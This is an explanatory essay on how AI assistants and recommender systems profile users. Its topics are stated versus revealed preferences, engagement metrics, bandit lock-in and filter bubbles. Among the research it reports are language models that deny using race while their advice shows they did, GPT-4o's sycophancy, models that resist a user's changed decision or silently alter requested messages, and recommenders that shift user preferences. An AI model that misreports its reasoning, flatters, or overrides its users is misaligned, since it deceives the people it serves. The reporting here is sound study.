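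The researchers then looked up what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's race. Stating a race changed the recommendations a lot, except for White users. Mentioning a group or activity associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect made little difference.

When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the models usually denied it if the user had only hinted at their race. But in the cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied using race, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were 17.1 per cent Black on average, compared with 12.5 per cent when requests gave no sign of race. Asking an assistant what it has assumed is therefore not a safe way to check its profile of a user.

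Knowing a person's group correctly also gives a model little information about what that person wants. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended a very short list of neighbourhoods, which contained just 7.8 per cent of the three cities' Black residents. The neighbourhoods Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained more than half.

Requests with no sign of race produced recommendations close to those that White users received, so removing the cues did not make the advice neutral. An unpersonalized baseline can therefore suit some groups better than others, and a designer who compares a profile against it should check the result for each group.

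All seven models date from 2024, and Kantharuban and colleagues caution that later training may change the results. The requests were also artificial. In 2026, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues found that salary advice barely differed between demographic groups, but that is only one kind of advice, so the finding doesn't show whether current models still steer people towards particular universities or neighbourhoods.

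Evidence on whether profiles are less accurate for some groups is also mixed. In Chen and colleagues' study of only 19 people, the dashboard's guesses were right less often for women than for men. Peters and colleagues found few differences in accuracy by age, gender, race, education or income. However, they had to pool all three chatbots and split each characteristic into two groups, such as White and non-White, so they could have missed a problem affecting one smaller group.

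A designer can test a current model by keeping a request fixed and changing only the cue, such as the charity where the user volunteers. Recommendations vary from run to run, so each version of the prompt needs many runs. If the recommendations differ on average between versions, the cue is affecting the advice, regardless of how the model answers when asked about it.

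## What users do and what they say they want

A designer can check a profile of a user's preferences against the user's stated preferences, which are what they say they want, or their revealed preferences, which are what their choices seem to show they want. The two often disagree. For example, a student might tell an assistant that they want to learn statistics, then choose a quick answer over guiding questions eight times in ten. A designer who relied on the student's statement would have the assistant teach, while one who relied on the choices would have it just give answers.

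### From shopping baskets to clicks

The idea of reading preferences from choices comes from economics. Economists used to explain purchases by the utility, or satisfaction, that people got from them, which nobody could measure. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson proposed a theory that needed only prices, purchases and a rule of consistency. If a shopper buys basket x when they could have afforded basket y, they should buy y only when they can't afford x. With p for the prices when they buy x, and p′ for the prices when they buy y, the rule is

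if p·x ≥ p·y, then p′·x > p′·y

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. Samuelson later named this approach revealed preference.

The student breaks the rule, because both kinds of help were available all ten times. Either something was different the two times they chose guiding questions, such as a later deadline, or their choices don't come from a single fixed preference.

Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that choices alone do not show what a person values. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both stay silent because their moral code forbids betrayal. An observer who saw only their choices might conclude that neither minds the extra time in prison. Similarly, a student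 might take quick answers to avoid holding up a group project, even though they would prefer to work things out. Sen thought economists overestimated how hard it is to learn what people want by talking to them, and underestimated how hard it is to learn this from their behaviour.

There are also good reasons to distrust what people say. "I want to learn" sounds better than "I want to finish by six", and saying it doesn't commit the student to anything. People forget what they did last month, and they describe what they would like without thinking about how long it would take. Choosing at least forces them to give something up. Data on behaviour is also plentiful, whereas few people answer surveys. Rich also distrusted self-description, and the BT website learned from sales.

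What users say and what they do tend to mislead in different ways. Users tend to describe themselves as they would like to be, and to choose whatever is easiest at the moment.

### Two selves sharing one user

A guest who empties a bowl of crisps at a party may want more, or may hope that somebody takes the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a mathematical model of online platforms. They split the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a reflective self, which looks ahead.

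The user views a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and after each item there is a probability q that it still is. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. The averages for one visit are

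items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the extra items the user viewed only on impulse.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five items on average. If the platform makes its content more compulsive without making it any better, this happens:

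| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | Items viewed per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the fourth, visits become 80 per cent longer while the user's benefit falls by 80 per cent. At 0.9, a visit would average 14 items and leave the user worse off than not visiting (a net benefit of −4). The reflective self would expect this and stay away. The platform would therefore see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

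Engagement can also rise because the content has improved. If nothing hooks the impulsive self but q rises to 0.875, the user again views eight items, and the net benefit is 8 instead of 2. A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell these cases apart, even if its only goal is its users' welfare.

Compulsive content can also benefit the user. Suppose the more compulsive items are also more enjoyable, so that v is 2 + 0.8p. The user is then best off when p is 0.5, with a net benefit of 6. But a platform that maximized the length of visits would raise p to about 0.9, where the user views almost 14 items and gets no net benefit.

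Engagement can be a misleading measure of what users want even when a platform doesn't appeal to impulse. For example, a platform might offer a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Similarly, guiding questions take more messages than a quick answer. If a company counts long conversations as a success, its assistant may push guiding questions on people who only need a result.

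Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out how far to trust engagement. A platform could ask people how much they had wanted to view and compare that with how much they viewed. If they wanted five items and viewed eight, the three extra imply that p is 0.75. The platform could also compare satisfaction after short and long visits. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop viewing.

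The model shows that engagement can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. It also counts only the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, a choice that Kleinberg and colleagues state openly. Real people can be wrong about what they want even when they reflect. Someone who plans to watch documentaries but always watches comedies may lack self-control, or may just like comedies more than they think.

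### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of preference on Twitter (now X). Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

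Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it (yes, no or indifferent). They answered further questions about political tweets. The most recent tweets were a useful baseline because they depended on whom people followed, but not on predictions of what would hold their attention.

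The algorithm favoured angry and divisive tweets. The tweets it selected expressed more anger than the most recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations), and were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (both by 0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Reading the algorithm's tweets made people feel worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and angrier (by 0.27), but also slightly happier (by 0.12).

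Overall, people said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So people's behavior agreed weakly with their stated preferences overall, but conflicted with them on political tweets. A platform could rank posts about cooking by engagement and still need to ask people which political posts they want to see.

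Giving people the political tweets they ask for could leave them hearing less from the other side. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated and built a new feed from the ten they said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, and the fall in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common in both feeds.

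This result also suggests that at least some participants answered candidly, since anyone trying to seem open-minded would presumably have asked for more tweets from their opponents.

The side effect may be avoidable. There were only three possible ratings, so many tweets tied, and Milli and colleagues first broke the ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets that did not attack opponents, hostility fell sharply without increasing people's exposure to their own side. The pattern may also be specific to politics. On Facebook, Amanda Agan and her co-authors found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference showed them fewer.

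The new feed drew on only about 20 tweets, and the algorithm had picked half of them. With a larger pool, people might have accepted polite tweets from opponents. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and some may have grown tired of rating.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A system that asks users for their opinion too early can learn the wrong thing. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

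OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, and for this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

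OpenAI's tests before the launch did not measure sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users and released the update. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

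The timing of feedback can matter as much as whether a system relies on users' words or their behaviour. OpenAI's first public explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy, copied to its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up is deliberate, but it may not reflect a user's considered judgement, because people usually give it soon after reading an answer, before they know whether the answer was any good. For example, a student may give a thumbs-up to an answer praising an essay that later gets a poor mark.

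OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, including those to memory. The update also changed one model for everyone rather than individual profiles. But an assistant that learned from each user's ratings separately could drift towards flattery for some users without any expert tester noticing.

### A student who takes the quick answer

Before deciding whether to believe the student's words or their choices, a designer should check how both came about. If the student made all eight choices on the evening before a deadline, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. If the quick answer appeared first, the student may never have considered the guiding questions. The student's statement may have been a reply to a welcome-screen question such as "Do you want to learn, or just get answers?", which practically tells people what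 to say.

Suppose the conflict remains, and that the two modes have these results for students like this one (the numbers are invented):

| | Quick answers | Guiding questions |
|---|---|---|
| Homework questions correct today | 90% | 75% |
| Similar questions correct a week later, without help | 40% | 60% |

If the assistant goes by what the student chooses, the student gets better homework marks but learns less. Following what the student said they wanted helps them learn more and respects their request. But an assistant that insists on guiding questions at midnight, when the homework is due in the morning, is being obtuse, and the student may switch to a different assistant and learn nothing from this one.

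A day or two after the deadline, when the student is no longer in a hurry, the assistant could tell them that they took the quick answer eight times out of ten and ask again what they would like next week. They may still say what sounds good, so it helps if their answer has a consequence. For example, the assistant could offer to put quick answers behind an extra click for a week, which a student who only wants to seem diligent has a reason to refuse.

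Another rule is to measure the outcome that the student named, which here means testing them a week later without help. The result can be combined with today's homework using the reward from Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, where λ is the weight on learning:

quick answers: 0.90(1 − λ) + 0.40λ

guiding questions: 0.75(1 − λ) + 0.60λ

Guiding questions score higher if λ is above about 0.43. The student's statement is evidence about λ, and the other numbers come from the tests. People often know their goals better than they know which method will achieve them. If the tests showed that this student learned nothing extra from guiding questions, wanting to learn would be no reason to use them.

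Measuring takes a lot of data, however. With these success rates, a student would have to answer about 48 test questions for each mode before the 20-point gap was twice its standard error. A designer would do better to combine results from many students who have the same goal, then start each new student with that goal in the mode that worked best.

Combining these rules is probably the best approach. The assistant can take the goal from what the student says, choose the default mode based on measured outcomes, and let the student override it for any request. If the student overrides it repeatedly, the assistant should ask again at a calmer moment before changing the default.

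### What OpenAI tells its models to do

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the version announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI describes instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but it also wants its models to understand intentions that an instruction leaves out.

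*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model should neither optimize for "immediate approval", which was the mistake with GPT-4o, nor privately decide what someone "really" wants, because that would replace the person's judgement with its own. For example, if a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret sending it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. By that standard, an assistant should not simply side with the reflective self, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model does, because the assistant has to guess what that self would say.

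According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask OpenAI's models for a particular point of view, but a model should not adopt one merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

Giving priority to instructions is not enough to resolve the student's case, because "just give me the answer" is also an instruction, and it conflicts with something the student said earlier. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes a similar example from the Model Spec. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to place the order straight away, which ignores the earlier request, or to refuse outright, which gives that request too much weight. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate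 exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

When a request conflicts with a skill that the user wants to learn, OpenAI wants the model to explain the trade-off briefly and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. It also warns against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture. The explanation is sensible the first time the student asks for a quick answer, but by the eighth it would be a lecture. An assistant might do better to ask once per assignment and remember the reply until the work is done.

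Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The cake example is fairly easy, since answering one question takes the user a few seconds. It would be harder if the user had made an exception every night for a month. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

One of the new requirements, that the model distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, applies directly to profiles. The student's profile could have one entry for "wants to learn statistics (stated on 3 September)" and another for "chose the quick answer 8 times out of 10, mostly the night before a deadline". A profile with only "prefers quick answers" would omit the student's own statement.

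## How an early guess confirms itself

Suppose the assistant reduces the student's history to "prefers quick answers" and acts on it. From then on, nearly all the reactions it collects are to quick answers. If these satisfy the student six times in ten, the entry looks correct. Guiding questions might satisfy the student seven times in ten, but the assistant will get no evidence of that unless it asks some.

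Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The player finds out only what the chosen machine pays (Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence, 2015, *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*). Lock-in occurs when an early guess keeps determining what the user gets, even if it was wrong.

Unlike visitors to the BT website, people who use a chat assistant can escape a wrong early guess by asking for something different. But they first have to suspect that something else would suit them better, and *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that they may never see the stored profile behind the answers.

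### The arithmetic of two early trials

Suppose mode A satisfies a user 60 per cent of the time and mode B 70 per cent. The system tries each once, then always uses the one with the higher estimate, staying with A in a tie. It starts from even priors, as if each mode had already succeeded once and failed once, so

estimate = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The chance that A succeeds and B fails is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 per cent. A's estimate is then 2/3 and B's is 1/3. B's estimate can't change while the system is using A, so the system tries B again only if A's estimate falls below 1/3.

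Four failures in a row would do it, but each success for A cancels two failures. In other words, B's return is four steps away, each failure of A brings it one step closer, and each success pushes it back two. If x is the chance of ever getting one step closer, then

x = 0.4 + 0.6x³

because A either fails next time, or succeeds and leaves three steps to make up. The solution is x ≈ 0.457, so the chance of making all four steps is x⁴, or 4.4 per cent. In the other 95.6 per cent of these cases, the system never tries B again. That is 0.18 × 0.956, or about 17 per cent of all users, left with the worse mode for good.

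Users can also lose B when both modes fail on their first trial, which happens 12 per cent of the time. The tie goes to A, and in 54 per cent of these cases B never gets a second trial. That adds 6.5 per cent of users, bringing the total who see B exactly once to nearly a quarter. Even after five trials of each mode, A would still be ahead a quarter of the time, though B would have a better chance of overtaking it later.

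Statisticians call a system greedy if it always picks the option that currently looks best. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when greedy choice can fail permanently. It can happen whenever there is a "decoy", an inferior option whose own success rate doesn't rule out its being the best. Mode A is a decoy because its success rate of 60 per cent gives no information about B. If the designer knew that the two rates always added up to 130 per cent, learning A's rate would reveal B's, and greedy choice would work. It can also work when users' situations vary enough and satisfaction depends on them in a simple way. A menu of interaction modes for one person rarely guarantees either condition.

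Handing the choice to a language model doesn't solve the problem. In many of the experiments in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), the model never picked the best option again after the first few rounds. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found that language-model agents choosing between two partners 50 times committed to one within a few rounds, often the worse one, and never reconsidered. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that making a model's output more random doesn't help much either, because it changes the surface behaviour more than the underlying strategy.

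Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that models explored less when the options had informative names. This improved results when the names were accurate but made them much worse when the names were misleading. A note such as "prefers brief answers" may have a similar effect, although the experiments did not test user profiles.

### When the user adapts, or switching costs too much

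In the example so far, the system stops learning but the user stays the same, so enough trials of B would reveal the mistake. Lock-in is harder to detect when the user adapts to what the system offers. A student who gets only quick answers may become good at asking narrow questions and lose practice at working through a problem. By spring, guiding questions might suit them less than they did in autumn. The profile would then be accurate, but partly because the assistant had acted on it.

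Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied almost 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 people. Users kept bringing new tasks, but within about five sessions they had settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests. Those who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29 per cent of later ones, compared with 2.5 per cent for everyone else. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's general tendency to be polite, but they do not claim that the early sessions caused the later habit. A system that infers thinking style from phrasing may therefore be picking up a habit from the user's first few sessions.

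Users can also change without any personalization. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. The study found that several changes over time came mainly from repeated use. To show that a profile changed users, a designer needs a comparison group that used the same assistant without a profile.

Lock-in can also persist when a user knows about a better option but finds switching too much work. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example. Somebody with a year of saved notes may keep an assistant whose manner no longer suits them, because they would have to start over with a new one.

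An assistant can resist a user's change of mind. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models discuss a personnel decision with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then reversed course and asked for a message carrying out the new decision. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only four and usually asked for an explanation first. Of the six models' 197 messages, 36 per cent contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology. When five of the models received the same requests without the history, they wrote all 130 messages.

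A human colleague who remembered the earlier discussion might also ask what had changed, so some of this resistance could be useful. Changing the message without saying so is harder to defend. In a separate experiment, 60 people asked a scripted assistant for a letter cancelling an investment, and it wrote one that only suspended the investment. Forty-five sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they wanted to cancel.

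### What simulations add

Simulations can show how these effects build up over many rounds, but the results depend on how researchers assume users behave. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt kept users' tastes fixed, so any narrowing had to come from the system. Each of 100 simulated users chose one new item per round, guided by their own taste and the item's rank. An item in tenth place had to be about six times as attractive as the top one to be chosen.

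When the recommenders learned from users' choices only once, behaviour became slightly too uniform and then recovered. When they retrained every round on choices they had influenced, users became more alike than their tastes justified, with no corresponding gain in satisfaction. The less well served users tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to allow for the recommender's influence reduced the uniformity and increased satisfaction. This reweighting requires a log of what the system showed as well as what people chose. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit, includes a version of the experiment that readers can run with different assumptions.

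*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose interests can change. The user has an interest, μ, in each of 100 items and clicks on an item with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−μ)). For items that people can grow to like, a click raises μ slightly and ignoring the item lowers it. The recommender shows five items at a time. Every version designed to choose well soon narrowed both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests to the same five items. Random recommendations also made interests drift, but much more slowly.

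The assumption about clicks does most of the work here. In a simpler version of the model, interest changes by the rule

μ(next) = (1 + k)μ + b

If k is positive, interest generally keeps moving toward an extreme. If k is between −2 and 0, as it might be for someone who tires of repetition, interest settles at −b/k however often the system shows the item. Only data from real people can show which case is closer to the truth. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) also criticizes the model for treating users and items as independent, when many recommenders work by comparing similar users.

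A system that plans ahead may have an incentive to change its users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates people who drift towards preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. It compares a recommender that maximizes immediate engagement with one that maximizes engagement over time. It also tests a penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences, or from the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

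| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got more engagement by moving people towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. The penalty prevented most of this but cut engagement by 30 per cent. It could also discourage welcome changes, such as a student coming to enjoy guiding questions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the experiment shows that manipulation can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

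With language models, the loop can run through a whole population. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled a group in which an AI learns from its users' beliefs and the users learn from the AI, each treating the other as an independent source. Everyone therefore counts some evidence twice. If there are N − 1 users, the AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and they give the AI's a weight of λ₂, the group becomes certain of something false when

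(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. With one user, the product of the weights has to exceed 1, so either the user or the AI must give the other's belief more weight than their own. By this model, a single profile is much less prone to lock-in than a shared system.

Qiu and colleagues then had a language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority. Opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics tested. Results from real chatbot logs were less consistent. On subjects such as politics and religion, the ideas in users' messages became less varied over time with GPT-4 but more varied with GPT-3.5. Variety fell faster after model updates, but in an analysis of individual heavy users, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant effect. The researchers call this early evidence. It concerns what users wrote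 collectively, not whether anyone's profile was wrong.

### Exploration, fading and resets

The most direct remedy is to schedule some exploration for each user. (The Gittins index on the BT site explored across visitors and did not retest one person.) For example, the system could use the mode that looks worse in one of every 20 sessions. If a user is wrongly kept on A and A's estimate has settled near 60 per cent, B needs an average of 10 to 12 trials to overtake it. That takes 200 to 240 sessions, or seven to eight months of daily use, but without exploration the system would usually never correct the mistake.

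For a user correctly profiled as B, exploration causes one extra disappointing session in 200. If A satisfied that user only 20 per cent of the time, it would cause one in 40. In the original example, exploration eventually lowers everyone's satisfaction by 0.5 percentage points, while lock-in lowers the average by at least 2.4. Unlike an early visitor to the BT site, a user who has these extra disappointing sessions also benefits from the exploration, provided they stay long enough.

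Burtini and colleagues point out that a fixed exploration rate keeps making some of the user's sessions worse even after the system is almost certain which mode suits them. The system could instead explore in all of the first five sessions, then with probability 5/t in session t. It would explore in about 31 of the first 1,000 sessions instead of 50, with half of those 31 in the first 50 sessions. The best schedule depends on how much the modes differ, which is what the system is trying to find out. A system that has almost stopped exploring will also be slow to detect a change in the user.

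Someone who has adapted to quick answers may dislike a single session of guiding questions simply because they are out of practice. A fair trial would have to last several sessions, but if the profile was right, the user would spend all of them in a style that doesn't suit them. Exploration can even make the narrowing worse. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, adding a little randomness to a recommender that knew the user's interests sped up the narrowing, because it uncovered items that the user could become hooked on faster. More randomness slowed it down. A steady supply of new items also helped, but an assistant with three interaction modes can't keep adding new modes.

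Another remedy is to let old evidence fade. If each observation loses 5 per cent of its weight every session, it has about half its original weight after 14 sessions. As B's early failure fades, B's estimate rises only to its starting value of 50 per cent. That is still below A's 60 per cent, so B isn't tried again until A has a bad run. Fading therefore works better alongside exploration.

With 5 per cent fading, the system's estimate of B for a correctly profiled user will keep varying by about 7 points either way, however long the user stays, so bad luck can move them to the worse mode. Burtini and colleagues warn that fading is efficient only if the designer knows how quickly things change. Evidence about prior knowledge should fade quickly, but an explicit instruction should probably not fade at all, or the user will have to keep repeating it.

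A reset discards the profile and starts again. Yang's results suggest that this can stop a model from resisting a new instruction, although a model with no history can't warn the user about a real contradiction. In the two-mode example, a reset gives a user stuck with A another chance. But a user who correctly had B would have to go through the two early trials again, with a 24 per cent chance that the system will drop B after one try, and restate everything else the profile had got right.

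A temporary reset avoids most of that loss. The user can turn memory off for one chat and compare the answers with the usual ones. If the new answers are better, the user can correct the profile. If not, only one chat has gone without memory.

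## What recommender systems show about lock-in and filter bubbles

Chat assistants that remember their users are too new to have produced much long-run evidence on lock-in. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or songs people see, are older, and researchers have tested them on hundreds of thousands of real users. The best-known warning about them is Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Nguyen's *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity* describes the worry that recommenders trap people in increasingly similar content and cut them off from the variety they learn from.

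The claim that recommender systems create filter bubbles and lock-in has four parts: personalization may reduce the variety of what people see, it may show them more extreme content, what they see may change their opinions, and those changes may last after the algorithm is gone. The last part is the closest to lock-in. Each part needs its own test because evidence for one doesn't establish another. For example, someone could listen only to true-crime podcasts for a year without any change in their politics.

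### Variety in podcasts and films

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that Spotify ran in April 2019 on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. This was a cold start for podcasts, though Spotify knew what music these users liked. For two weeks, they all saw a shelf of ten suggestions labelled "Podcasts to Try". For about half of them, a neural network chose the suggestions based on their music history and demographics. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own age group, gender and country.

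The personalized shelf raised the number of podcasts played by 29 per cent, from about 77 to 99 per 1,000 users. All of the gain came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast.

Holtz and colleagues measured variety by the entropy of each person's listening across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. Entropy, which CAPE used to measure uncertainty, is 0 here for someone who plays a single category and 1 bit for someone who splits their listening equally between two. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5 per cent lower with the personalized shelf. Personalization also changed who became a listener, so that comparison isn't quite fair. For people who would have listened either way, the researchers' estimate is equivalent to a fall of about 0.1 bits. Listeners also became less alike. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories was from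 the group's average rose by 6 per cent.

This is the pattern Pariser warned about, on a small scale, but it depends on which users are counted. Average variety across all users rose by 21 per cent, because people who play nothing have an entropy of zero and personalization turned some of them into listeners.

Spotify chose the suggestions in advance and never updated them, and the shelf disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a single early guess, and could not have produced a feedback loop like those in the simulations described earlier. Listening that began elsewhere in the app also became about 3 per cent less varied, so the guess may have influenced what people looked for on their own. But the effects shrank quickly after the two weeks, and some disappeared. Some of the later decline may have occurred only because Spotify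 gave everyone the personalized shelf in late May.

In *Exploring the filter bubble*, Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) looked for narrowing over a longer period on MovieLens, a site where people rate films and get recommendations. They used tags from users to measure how similar the films were, and compared the beginning of people's rating histories with the end. The recommended films became slightly more alike over time. But there was less narrowing among people who took the recommendations than among those who didn't, and the people who took them also rated films more highly.

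However, the people who followed MovieLens's recommendations chose to do so, and they may have been more adventurous to begin with. If so, the recommender didn't cause the difference. Spotify avoided this problem by assigning people at random, but its baseline was a list of hits for each demographic group, so the experiment didn't compare recommendations with no recommendations.

Holtz and colleagues cite two more field experiments with conflicting results. On a news site, personalization made individuals' reading less varied, even in sections that weren't personalized. In a study of sales, recommendations left the variety of each customer's purchases the same or slightly higher but made customers' purchases more alike. Suppose four people each listen to a different podcast, A, B, C or D, and a recommender persuades all of them to play A and B instead. Each person now hears two podcasts instead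 of one, but the group as a whole hears only two instead of four. Anyone who claims that personalization narrows what people see therefore has to specify whether they mean each person's variety or the group's, and what they are comparing it with.

### How soon TikTok acts on early signals

A recommender can limit the damage from a wrong early guess by continuing to explore. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and Zannettou (2024) developed a way for outsiders to check whether TikTok does this. They label each video in a user's history as exploration or exploitation (serving an interest the user has already shown). They compare real users' histories with those of automated accounts and with a random baseline, and test how much watching, liking and following affect which videos TikTok recommends.

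A later audit, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), suggests that how quickly TikTok exploits an interest depends on how the user signals it. Exploitation rose steadily when an account showed an interest by watching videos. When the account liked them instead, TikTok explored heavily at first and switched to strong exploitation only after about 1,000 videos, or more than eight hours of viewing at 30 seconds each. By comparison, BT's site acted on ten clicks and CNET's on five.

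The figure of 1,000 may not hold for long, because TikTok can change its algorithm at any time without telling anyone. The audit's subtitle refers to "poor reproducibility" and "short-term validity", and its results for following accounts differed from those of Vombatkere and colleagues, possibly because TikTok had started to explore more with new users.

### Whether YouTube led people to more extreme videos

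In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube always seemed to recommend something more extreme, so that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a rabbit hole. It differs from a filter bubble in that the recommendations become increasingly extreme instead of staying the same.

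The evidence for rabbit holes is thin. Liu and colleagues describe an audit in which Haroon and others used 100,000 automated accounts and found that recommendations grew more extreme from one video to the next, but only slightly. Such an audit also can't show what a person would have watched without the recommendations.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tackled that problem with groups of four bots. All four first watched the same 60 videos from a real American user's history. One bot then kept following that history for another 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One of these picked the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage. The researchers did this for 125 histories. They took 93 of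 these from a far-right group that made up only about 1 per cent of all histories, because critics worry about such viewers.

On average, the bots that let YouTube choose watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the real person. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. It changed little as the bots watched more videos.

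Hosseinmardi and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences. The copied histories already included videos that people had found through recommendations, so they don't record what those people would have watched without a recommender. The experiment does show that someone who let YouTube make every choice would have ended up with a more moderate mix of videos. This result applies only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm, so Tufekci may have been right in 2018.

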